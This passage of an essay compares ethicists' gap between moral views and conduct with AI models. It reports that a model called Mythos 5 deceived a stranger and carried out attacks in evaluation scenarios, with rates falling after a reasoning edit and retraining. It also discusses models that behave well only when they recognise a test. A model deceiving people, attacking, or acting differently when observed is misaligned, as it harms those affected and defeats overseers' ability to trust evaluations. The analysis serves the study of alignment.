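The studies of ethicists support this choice of emphasis, since professors who had spent years on those questions behaved much like their colleagues. The studies don't show that a company can train practical wisdom directly. Anthropic published the constitution in January 2026, and Mythos 5 tried to deceive a stranger six months later.

### Where the parallel with ethicists fails

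Professors' reports of their own conduct were often wrong, but nobody doubted that the professors had moral opinions. It is less clear that a model has any. Training can reward a model for condemning harm when someone asks about it, without giving it a belief that guides what it does in other settings. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may have carried over to direct questions better than to long, difficult tasks. If so, the model may have acquired separate habits for answering and for acting, and it would be wrong to say that it fails to live by its beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to verify what models say about themselves.

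Anthropic's edit is some evidence that a model's judgment and conduct are connected. Writing a concern about harm into Mythos 5's early reasoning cut the attacks from 83 to 13 percent, which should not have happened if that concern had no influence on what the model did. The judgment seems able to guide the model when it comes up early in the task. Professors' opinions and conduct were also connected, though only loosely.

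The other difference is that developers can retrain a model. A professor's habits may last for decades, whereas the rate in AISI's scenarios was 60 percent for Mythos 5 and 0.3 percent for Mythos 5.1. A result about one model may therefore be out of date within months, and a bad result gives the developer something to fix. But retraining could teach a model to behave well only in situations that resemble the tests. To check for this, researchers would need to observe the retrained model in situations it does not recognize as tests, which becomes harder as models get better at recognizing them.
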